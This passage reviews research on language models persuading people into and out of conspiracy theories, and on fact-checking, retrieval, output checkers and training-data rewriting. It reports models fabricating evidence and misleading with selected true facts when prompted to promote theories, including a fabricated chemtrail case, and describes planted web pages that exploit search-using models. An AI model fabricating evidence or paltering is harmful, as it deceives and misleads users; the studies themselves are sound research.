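In the first two experiments, belief rose and fell by similar amounts, and the difference could be due to chance. Nearly all of the theories were false (an automated check rated 91% false and 2% true), so the debunking side was usually right, but this gave it no clear advantage on average. Being right may have helped among the people who changed their minds most. With the safeguards removed, 16% of those who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

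OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference. The standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards. In one conversation, the model gave a participant fabricated evidence that the government uses chemtrails (supposed chemicals in aircraft trails) to control people's behaviour, and the participant's confidence in the theory rose from 49% to 99%.

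That participant's confidence dropped to 10% after a correction. Everyone who had heard the case for a theory read a notice that the AI might have lied to them, and then talked to a second copy of GPT-4o that rebutted the false claims one by one. This left average belief 5.8 points below where it had started in the first experiment and 3.2 points below in the second. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The correction came immediately, participants were told which source might have lied, and the correcting model had a transcript of everything the first one had said. Someone misled outside the study is unlikely to get all of that. The researchers also did not follow participants over time, so nobody knows whether a belief promoted by a chatbot lasts two months, as the effect of debunking did.

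### Which side people preferred

Participants rated the model more favorably when it argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one. In the first experiment, those who heard the case for a theory rated the arguments as stronger than those who heard the case against (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84) and said the model gave them more information that was new to them (6.15 out of 10, compared with 5.14). They also found it more collaborative and no more biased. Their general trust in AI rose more, by 0.52 on a seven-point scale compared with 0.37. The second experiment had similar results, though the difference in trust was only marginal.

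One sentence in the paper reports the opposite, that people rated the AI higher across all four experiments when it was debunking. This sentence probably swaps the two groups' labels by mistake, because the abstract, the detailed results of the first two experiments and the discussion all report higher ratings for the AI when it was promoting conspiracy theories.

Participants may have preferred the model that argued for the conspiracy theory because they had picked theories they found partly credible. That model agreed with them to some extent, while the model arguing against the theory told them they were wrong. People's reactions did not show that they were being misled, so a developer who relied on user ratings to choose between the two versions might well choose the one that misleads people.

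People who trusted AI more at the start moved further in whichever direction the model argued, while frequent users of AI moved less. Political party, religiosity and age had no reliable effect.

### Using only accurate claims

In the third experiment, a short instruction withdrew the model's permission to invent evidence, required it to always use accurate and truthful arguments, and asked it to aim for both accuracy and persuasion. The average rise in belief fell to 4.6 points, while debunking lost little or none of its effectiveness.

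The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't really try. It often started presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations. In the other 85%, the model did argue for the theory, but had only 64% of the effect that the standard model had without the instruction.

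Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the conversations in which the model changed sides, but their figures suggest that the weaker arguments mattered at least as much. If the model had promoted the theory every time with 64% of its former effect, the rise would have dropped from 11.9 points to about 7.6. The conversations in which it argued against the theory would account for the remaining drop to 4.6.

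The researchers compared separately recruited groups instead of randomly assigning people to receive the instruction or not. Participants in the third experiment were 48 years old on average, about 11 years younger than those in the second. Age did not predict how much people's beliefs changed, and debunking had about the same effect in both groups, so the age difference is unlikely to explain the result. But the researchers tested only one wording on one model. Someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory would also leave the instruction out, so it is useful mainly to developers, who can put it where users can't remove it.

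### Misleading people with true facts

Even with the instruction, the model still increased belief, and about 94% of its claims were not false by the study's measure. A speaker can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive ones, leaving out context, or placing two facts side by side so the listener infers a connection. Negotiation researchers call this paltering. For example, a model could describe the Tuskegee study accurately and then ask why anyone would trust health officials about a new vaccine. Each sentence might pass a fact-check, but the Tuskegee study isn't evidence that the new vaccine is dangerous.

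The experiments suggest that promoting conspiracy theories with accurate claims works well. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, Costello and colleagues found that the model still raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, nearly as much as in all conversations. In the third, it raised belief by 5.1 points. These are after-the-fact comparisons, with about 100 conversations in each group. Although theories that lend themselves to accurate arguments may also be easier to promote, the model evidently did not need to lie to raise belief.

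This is a problem for any safeguard that checks claims one at a time, and for training on claim–correction pairs, which usually present a statement that is false by itself. A model could reject every such statement and still assemble true ones into a misleading case. Training it to notice this would require examples in which each fact is true but the conclusion doesn't follow.

### Three models complied and one mostly refused

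The fourth experiment randomly assigned 1,272 people to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5.2, all with their developers' default safeguards. The prompts again allowed the models to invent evidence.

| Model told to promote the theory | Tried to promote it | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
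| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

When researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and declined to take part in another 15.6%. As a result, people assigned to hear the case for a theory ended up believing it less. The researchers hadn't told the model to be accurate, so a developer can evidently build in a restriction on promoting conspiracy theories.

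When told to debunk, Claude, Grok and Gemini lowered belief by 17.1, 18.5 and 25.3 points. The effects were larger than GPT-4o's for both raising and lowering belief, but the conversations were also longer, and the models wrote about twice as many words. Among the three models that complied, the most accurate raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results give no sign that a higher proportion of lies made a model more persuasive.

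One model's refusal also doesn't show that newer models in general will refuse, since the more recent Claude Mythos 5.1 wrote Moon-hoax claims when instructed to.

### What people would say in public

Changing what someone believes may not change what they tell others. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. A panel of five AI models scored whether each post supported the theory.

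After debunking, the share of people who would probably post in support of their theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Promoting the theory had much less effect. The share who would post in support rose by 8.8 points after conversations with Claude and 8.5 after Grok, but neither increase was quite statistically significant. It did not clearly change after Gemini, and it fell by 20.8 points after GPT-5.2, which had mostly argued against the theory.

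In conversations where the model followed its instructions, debunking changed people's posts about three times as much as promotion did. Across all conversations the ratio was 28, but GPT-5.2's refusals inflate that figure. The difference appeared even among people whose private belief had not moved in the direction the model argued. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, because sharing a falsehood can damage their reputation.

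If the result holds outside the experiment, chatbots that promote conspiracy theories may lead more people to believe them privately than to advocate them publicly. But for ethical reasons, participants didn't post anything, and a stated intention to share is only a rough guide to behaviour. People who say nothing online may still act on a false belief about a vaccine or an election.

### Events too recent for the training data

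A model can draw on decades of investigations and rebuttals to correct conspiracy theories about the Moon landings or 9/11, but not to correct a theory that is a few days old. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied theories about two recent events, the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They began each experiment within a week of the event.

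The two samples were 472 and 1,042 Americans who suspected a conspiracy. Half talked to a Gemini model that tried to change their minds. A quarter read a list of 15 checked facts about the event, and the other quarter discussed with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions. The table shows how many more points, out of 100, belief fell after the debunking conversation than in each comparison group.

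| What participants rated | Trump, compared with pet chat | Trump, compared with fact list | Kirk, compared with pet chat | Kirk, compared with fact list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The theory in their own words | 7.0 | 5.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Whether there was a cover-up or conspiracy | 7.0 | 3.2 (not significant) | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| Whether there were hidden factors | 7.6 | 4.5 | 7.6 | 6.2 |

These effects are roughly half the size of those in the 2024 study, but the events were only days old. By subtraction, reading the fact list lowered people's belief in their own theory by about one point more than talking about pets did. Much the same information seems to have been far more effective in conversation, presumably because the model applied it to each person's doubts.

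Both events happened after the model's training data ended, so the researchers compiled these facts from news reports and put them in its prompt. The model had no other information about the event in the Trump experiment, but in the Kirk experiment it could also search the web, only to verify facts. The Trump prompt listed what investigators had confirmed, such as the gunman's identity, then rumours already disproved, such as the claim that the shooting was staged. It also marked some questions as open, including the motive, so that the model would not claim to know the answer.

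Giving the model the facts did not always overcome what it had learned before. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, about one in 30 of those meant to debunk, the model told people that Kirk had not been murdered. A likely reason is that he was alive in all of its training text.

Investigators knew almost nothing about the motive of the man who shot Trump, and in that experiment the model relied less on evidence than it had in conversations about older theories. It more often recommended caution while facts were scarce, asked people what would change their minds, and pointed them to reliable sources. It may also have helped that the theories were new, because their supporters had not yet accumulated much evidence either.

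The evidence of a lasting benefit was weaker. Two months later, after a second attempt on Trump's life, people who had been through the debunking conversation had about half the odds of thinking the truth would stay hidden from most people. But the Kirk conversations had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later mass shooting at a church in Michigan. They seemed to reduce belief in other conspiracy theories by 3.3 points, though this result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for differences in who returned for the follow-up.

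In each experiment, the researchers decided in advance that the theories were unsupported and told the model to argue against them. The model did not investigate the shootings. If one of the suspicions had been right, the same instructions would have led it to argue against the truth, which is why the list of open questions in the prompt was important.

### What this means for training data

None of these experiments varied the model's pretraining data, so they can't show whether more conspiratorial text would make a model better at debunking or whether less would make it worse. They show that a model with ordinary training and a suitable prompt can already lower belief by 11 points or more, and that the same model can usually be prompted to raise it instead. For the two shootings, the model could rebut theories that were absent from its training data, as long as somebody supplied the facts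 in context. That is evidence against the strong claim that a model must train on a falsehood before it can rebut it. The model may still have learned how such arguments usually go from earlier theories in its training data.

Filtering conspiracy theories out of the training data would probably not remove a model's ability to promote them. The prompts encouraged models to invent evidence, and a model that can write fluent fiction can make up a lie it has never read. A model can also mislead people with true facts, which it learns from histories and news reports that any developer would keep.

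Whether a model talks people into or out of conspiracy theories seems to depend on its instructions and post-training. Adding the accuracy instruction to the prompt, with no other change, removed more than half of GPT-4o's effect when promoting a theory. GPT-5.2's refusals probably come from post-training, since GPT-4o, an earlier model from the same developer, complied almost every time. But the two models also differ in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

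Training data could still matter because the accuracy instruction works only if the model can distinguish accurate claims from false ones. GPT-4o did this well enough for the instruction to cut its false claims from 22.8% to 5.9%. A model that had absorbed a falsehood in training, like those of Churina and Slocum and their colleagues, might repeat it while following the instruction, because it would no longer treat the claim as false, though nobody has tested this.

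A direct test would be to train copies of one model on filtered, unfiltered and corrected versions of the same corpus, then have each copy argue for and against conspiracy theories with randomly assigned people, with and without the accuracy instruction. The test would need roughly 1,000 people per copy to reliably detect a three-point difference in how well two copies debunk, judging by how much individual reactions varied in the first GPT-4o experiment.

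## Who decides what is false, and what are the alternatives?

Training a model on labelled falsehoods requires a list of them, and most such lists come from professional fact-checkers. Fact-checkers seldom contradict each other outright, but they often differ over partly true claims and sometimes have to withdraw a verdict. A developer can instead keep the verdicts outside the model, where people can inspect and change them. The best-tested way is to look up evidence when a user asks, though this works much better for claims that somebody has already checked.

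### How often fact-checkers agree

*"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared 11,639 articles from Snopes with 10,710 from PolitiFact, another American fact-checking site. Only 749 of the Snopes claims had a match at PolitiFact. The two sites gave the same rating to 69.6% of these matched claims. Merging "mostly false" with "false" and "mostly true" with "true" raised agreement only to 74.2%.

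The researchers then examined the 228 claims with different ratings. In 98 cases the ratings differed because the sites use different scales. Snopes, for example, has labels such as "satire" that PolitiFact lacks. In 59 the sites had emphasised different things. Both found that members of Congress had not raised their own pay by 21%, but PolitiFact called the claim "mostly false" because their office budgets had grown. In another 57 the sites had checked slightly different claims. Most of the rest differed because the sites had checked them at different times, and only one was a real contradiction. That count depends on the researchers' judgement of which differences were real contradictions, and a developer who needs one label per claim still has to choose between the two ratings.

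Some agreement happens by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's κ (kappa), which corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If two checkers each call half of all claims false, they will agree on half by chance, and agreement on 76% gives a κ of 0.52. That was the κ for PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker in an early draft of a paper by the political scientist Chloe Lim, according to Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017). In the published version, Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, reported that the two agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on claims rated "half true" or "mostly false".

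Agreement may be lower still for whole news articles. In a 2021 experiment by Allen and colleagues, all three fact-checkers agreed on only 49.3% of 207 articles. This figure is second-hand, from *Studies show professional fact checking is subjective* (2024), an opinion piece on the conservative site The Patriot Post. In the same experiment, small, politically balanced groups of ordinary people did about as well as the professionals, so developers could also get labels from such groups.

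### Late, missing and one-sided verdicts

In September 2020, PolitiFact gave its worst rating, "Pants on Fire", to the claim that the coronavirus was man-made. It withdrew the article in May 2021 because scientists' disagreement over the virus's origin had become more widespread. Editing a web page takes minutes, but a model trained on the original verdict would keep repeating it until someone retrained the model, and even then the correction might be incomplete.

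Conspiracy theories are especially easy to mislabel as false, because the people who know the truth may be hiding it. In the autumn of 1972, the White House was still denying any part in the Watergate burglary. A tape released in August 1974 proved that, six days after the break-in, President Nixon had approved a plan to use the CIA to obstruct the FBI's investigation. The Tuskegee study ran for 40 years before newspapers exposed it in 1972. Anyone who relied on official denials to compile a list of "debunked" theories could have included both.

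Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Changes in the evidence explain few of the disagreements between Snopes and PolitiFact, but those sites mostly check claims soon after they spread, and a cover-up can last for decades. Developers could reduce the risk by dating every verdict and separating "no evidence supports this" from "evidence shows this is false". In late 1972, only the first label would have been defensible for the claim that Nixon was personally involved in Watergate.

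Fact-checkers also mostly choose to check claims that look doubtful. Only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes' rated a claim true or mostly true. A model trained on such an archive therefore gets proportionally little practice at confirming claims, although these articles still number roughly 4,500, nearly three times the number of false claims in the main immunization experiment. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites research in which confirming accurate content strengthened people's belief in it, so these articles may help a model reinforce accurate beliefs as well as avoid calling true claims false.

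Fact-checking coverage also varies between languages. Raza and colleagues expect that a model immunised only against English claims will not be protected in other languages, and they want independent fact-checkers in many languages to supply the data. Where fact-checkers are scarce, models may rely on propaganda instead. When NewsGuard asked in Mandarin how many Taiwanese people had signed a petition to impeach their president, the chatbot DeepSeek relied on a Russian state outlet's Mandarin site and repeated its claim that more than a third of the population had signed.

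### Should developers use only settled claims?

Raza and colleagues would train models only on claims that are clearly discredited by broad consensus, and have people review contested ones. Lim's results support this, because fact-checkers agree most on claims that are clearly true or clearly false. But the rule would leave far fewer claims to train on. A developer who required matching verdicts from Snopes and PolitiFact would keep at most 521 claims from more than 22,000 articles, and some of those would be true. The remaining claims would also tend to be well known, and current models already correct well-known claims most reliably. The rule therefore makes the labels less likely to be wrong partly by removing the claims on which models most need help.

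Critics can object that somebody still has to decide who counts as an expert and when a question is settled. A developer that gets this wrong may put the same mistake, with a confident explanation, into millions of conversations, while a newspaper misleads only its own readers, who can compare it with other newspapers. A government could also press developers to add claims that embarrass it to the list of falsehoods. The makers of the TildeOpen model filtered Russian-language political text to offset state propaganda, and someone who approves of that might still not want every developer or ministry to have the same power.

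Supporters can reply that developers can't avoid choosing. Training on the web as it is favours whoever publishes the most, and filtering also requires a judgement about what is false. A published list of claims, with sources and dates, would at least let outsiders find mistakes. That is a good argument for openness, but it doesn't settle who should decide disputed claims. That question matters little for the Moon landings but a great deal for a recent election or a new vaccine, where the case for keeping verdicts out of the model's parameters is strongest.

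### Looking up the evidence

In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents for those most relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's prompt. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 15 models with more than 6,000 claims from PolitiFact. For each claim, the models had to identify PolitiFact's rating on its six-point scale or say that they lacked enough information.

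They scored the models with F1, which combines two quantities. Precision $P$ is the share of a model's uses of a label that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of the items deserving that label that the model finds. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

If a model calls ten claims false, is right about eight of them, and misses eight other false claims, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.62. DeVerna and colleagues calculated F1 for each rating and averaged the results.

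Ordinary models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 when given just the claim and the name of whoever made it, and reasoning models did little better. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the scores of Google's Gemini models, apparently because they rarely retrieved anything useful. The researchers then built a collection of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave each model the summaries that most closely matched the claim. This raised the ordinary models' scores by 0.26 to 0.66, and GPT-4o reached 0.90.

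The improvement is less impressive than it looks. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the search put the right article among the top three results 96% of the time, so the models could usually read the answer. Snopes and PolitiFact agree on about 70% of the claims they both rate, and a model that seems to agree with PolitiFact more often than that is probably copying the verdict rather than assessing the evidence. The low scores without help also understate the models' ability, because choosing between "false" and "mostly false" is hard even for professionals. In an earlier study that DeVerna and colleagues cite, GPT-3 was right nearly 70% of the time when it only had to choose between true and false.

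The experiment gives strong evidence that a model can use a fact-check once it has one. Deleting a withdrawn verdict from the collection takes effect immediately, with no retraining. But somebody has to write the fact-checks first, and PolitiFact's archive took about 18 years to build. DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news.

Chatbots still handle new false claims poorly. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put false claims circulating online to several chatbots and found 39 major errors in five months. Most of the models it tested misidentified an AI-generated picture of a broken aircraft window as real. Some chatbots gave the right answer days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles, while others kept repeating the error. Chatbots did better in the test by NPR and NewsGuard. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel,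 2026) reports that they failed to challenge a recent false story in only 12 of 180 answers. But NewsGuard had already written a fact-check of every story in that test, so the result doesn't show how chatbots handle stories that no one has fact-checked yet.

Retrieval can also bring in the falsehood itself. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) studied planted pages on subjects with little reliable coverage. When a model cited or used such a page, it gave no warning about the source 73% of the time. Models warned more often when questions were worded sceptically, but a person who believes a rumour is unlikely to word a question that way. Linking to a good source doesn't guarantee that the source supports the answer. NPR describes research that found no support in the cited pages for about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. However, search can reach across languages.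 The digital literacy researcher Mike Caulfield told NPR that the only debunking of some conspiracy theories was in Turkish, and that chatbots had found and summarised it.

Retrieval also doesn't settle who decides what is false, because somebody chooses the sources. The sites that GPT-4o cited were mostly reliable by NewsGuard's ratings, but leaned left on a scale based on which Americans shared them on Twitter. That scale measures a site's audience rather than its accuracy, but users who distrust the sources may still reject the answer. They can at least see the sources, which they can't do when the model answers from its parameters.

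### Checking the finished answer

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and check what it writes. Alber and colleagues, who planted false medical articles in a training corpus, built a checker that uses a knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as the one between a drug and the disease it treats. The checker extracts the relationships stated in an answer, looks each one up in the graph and flags the answer if any are missing.

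*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a checker caught 91.9% of the harmful passages in a test, and that about four in five of the passages it flagged were harmful, for an F1 score of 85.7%. This is good evidence that a checker can catch falsehoods a model has absorbed, because the checker doesn't rely on the model to judge what is true.

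Precision depends heavily on how common harmful passages are. If half of the test passages were harmful, those figures imply that the checker also flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. If only 20 of 1,000 passages from a deployed model were harmful, the checker would catch 18 of them and flag about 220 harmless ones, so about one flag in 13 would be correct. The checker could still help decide which answers need a second look, but a hospital couldn't simply block everything it flagged.

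The method suits medicine, where researchers have catalogued many thousands of relationships between drugs, diseases and symptoms. However, it will flag a true discovery that nobody has added to the graph, and it may pass a misleading answer made up of true relationships. Conspiracy theories are mostly about who did what and why, and no comparable database covers secret plots. A checker for them would probably have to search news reports and official records, and would share the weaknesses of other retrieval methods.

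### A separate detector

Developers could train a second, smaller model on misinformation and use it to screen documents or answers, so that the main model never has to be trained on the false text. Users don't interact with this detector, so it can't repeat a conspiracy theory to them. This approach depends on the detector's accuracy, which is sometimes poor.

*Long Live Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 900 Reddit comments about three claims, which PolitiFact had rated "mostly false", "false" and "Pants on Fire". One claim was that a billionaire couple owns almost all the water in California. The models had to decide whether each comment expressed belief in the claim, corrected it or did neither. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on some of the comments and tested them on the rest. The other seven were zero-shot, meaning they received instructions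 but no training examples.

The table gives F1 scores for RoBERTa, the best fine-tuned model, and four of the zero-shot models. The general labels were phrases such as "spreads misinformation", while the specific labels, such as "outrage" and "endorse", were tailored to the discussion of each claim. RoBERTa learned from examples and used neither kind of label. The last two columns show averages across the three topics.

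| Model | Belief, general labels | All three classes, general labels | Belief, specific labels | All three classes, specific labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 0.52 | 0.62 | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Gemini Flash Lite 2.5 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

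Lee, Tian and colleagues emphasise that RoBERTa scored 0.52 on belief, while no zero-shot model with balanced results exceeded 0.34. The small Llama model reached 0.47, but did badly at recognising comments that neither expressed belief in the claim nor corrected it. With the specific labels, all three commercial models scored slightly higher than RoBERTa on belief, so much of its lead came from the vague instructions given to the others. But the comparison using specific labels favours the commercial models, because the researchers chose those labels after reading the test comments.

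RoBERTa's F1 of 0.52 is only slightly better than the score from labelling every comment "belief". A third of the comments expressed belief, so that approach would have a precision of one third, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.50. If RoBERTa's precision and recall were equal, it found about half of the believing comments and wrongly flagged 24% of the others. With the same error rates on a forum where 5% of comments express belief, only about one flag in ten would be right. Moderators might use such a detector to decide which comments to read first. A developer who used it to clean training data would leave in about half of the believing comments and discard about a quarter of the others.

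Part of the difficulty is inherent in the task, since corrections often contain a source or a word like "actually", while belief can take the form of a joke or an angry remark. Two human annotators disagreed on about one comment in six. The detector is trained only to recognise whether somebody accepts a given claim, so a fact-checker still has to say that the claim is false. The test comments concerned the same three claims as the training comments, so the study doesn't show whether the detector works on new rumours.

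The small model is cheaper to run, taking 0.007 seconds per comment and needing no outside service. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about $3 per 1,000 comments, which becomes expensive for a site with millions of posts.

Large models can also reject true news too readily. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) examined 85 cases in which GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-V3.2 had rejected a true entertainment story. In about two-thirds, the model's stated reason was that nobody could verify a celebrity's private life, or that entertainment reporting was generally unreliable. Rewriting the stories in the style of serious news often helped little. Even accurate verdicts may not help readers much. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), an older model identified 90% of false headlines, but showing people its verdicts did not significantly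 improve their ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

### Making the correction the main text

A developer who wants the model to know about a conspiracy theory could rewrite the documents that promote it. A page arguing that the flag on the Moon waved in the wind would become an account of how the astronauts planted it, with one sentence saying what hoax believers claim and why they are wrong. The model would still train on the whole page, but nearly all of it would be true.

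Rewriting a page to correct it should work better than putting a warning label on the original. The labelled documents in Slocum and colleagues' experiments came with little text that gave the right answer, whereas a rewritten page states it directly. It also keeps the names and details a model needs to recognise the theory when a user mentions it.

Nobody appears to have tested this on a large collection of conspiracy theories. The nearest experiments used harmful text, bad medical advice and a few posts about bushfires, and in each, rewriting or replacing the text worked better than removing it or leaving it alone. Research by Morgan Wack and colleagues gives some indirect support. Abu-Fadel reports that models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that none had, and an exploratory analysis suggested that corrections in the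 training data could influence later answers. But fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which models may reject more often anyway, and the models could have found the fact-checks by searching.

Generating the text is easy, but knowing what to write is harder. Ordinary rewriting preserved about two-thirds of the claims that Graf and colleagues had planted, so the rewriting model again needs a trustworthy list of which statements are false and what is true instead. An error in that list would appear in the training data as fact, with no label to help anyone find it. Rewriting also can't help with a rumour that begins after training ends.

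### What developers have disclosed

Developers publish little about how they treat false claims in training data. No major developer appears to have said publicly that it trains on labelled conspiracy theories or on claims paired with corrections. The lack of such statements isn't evidence that they don't, because companies rarely describe their fine-tuning data in detail.

Meta made the most direct recent statement, in response to the NPR test. A spokesperson, Dana Still, said the company's protections run "from filtering the data the model learns from, to safety-focused training". Meta didn't specify in the statement whether it filters for falsehood or only for things like abuse and spam. Smaller developers have sometimes been more specific, as with TildeOpen's filtering of Russian political text.

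Other companies described the behaviour they want from their models rather than the data they train them on. OpenAI pointed NPR to the Model Spec, its public guide to how its models should behave, which at the time included an instruction to rely on evidence from reliable sources. Anthropic said it designs Claude to note when claims are disputed or sources conflict.

Search companies also correct individual answers after somebody reports them. Google said it had already updated some of its responses to NPR's questions, and Microsoft's search engine no longer produces an AI summary for the failed queries NPR sent.
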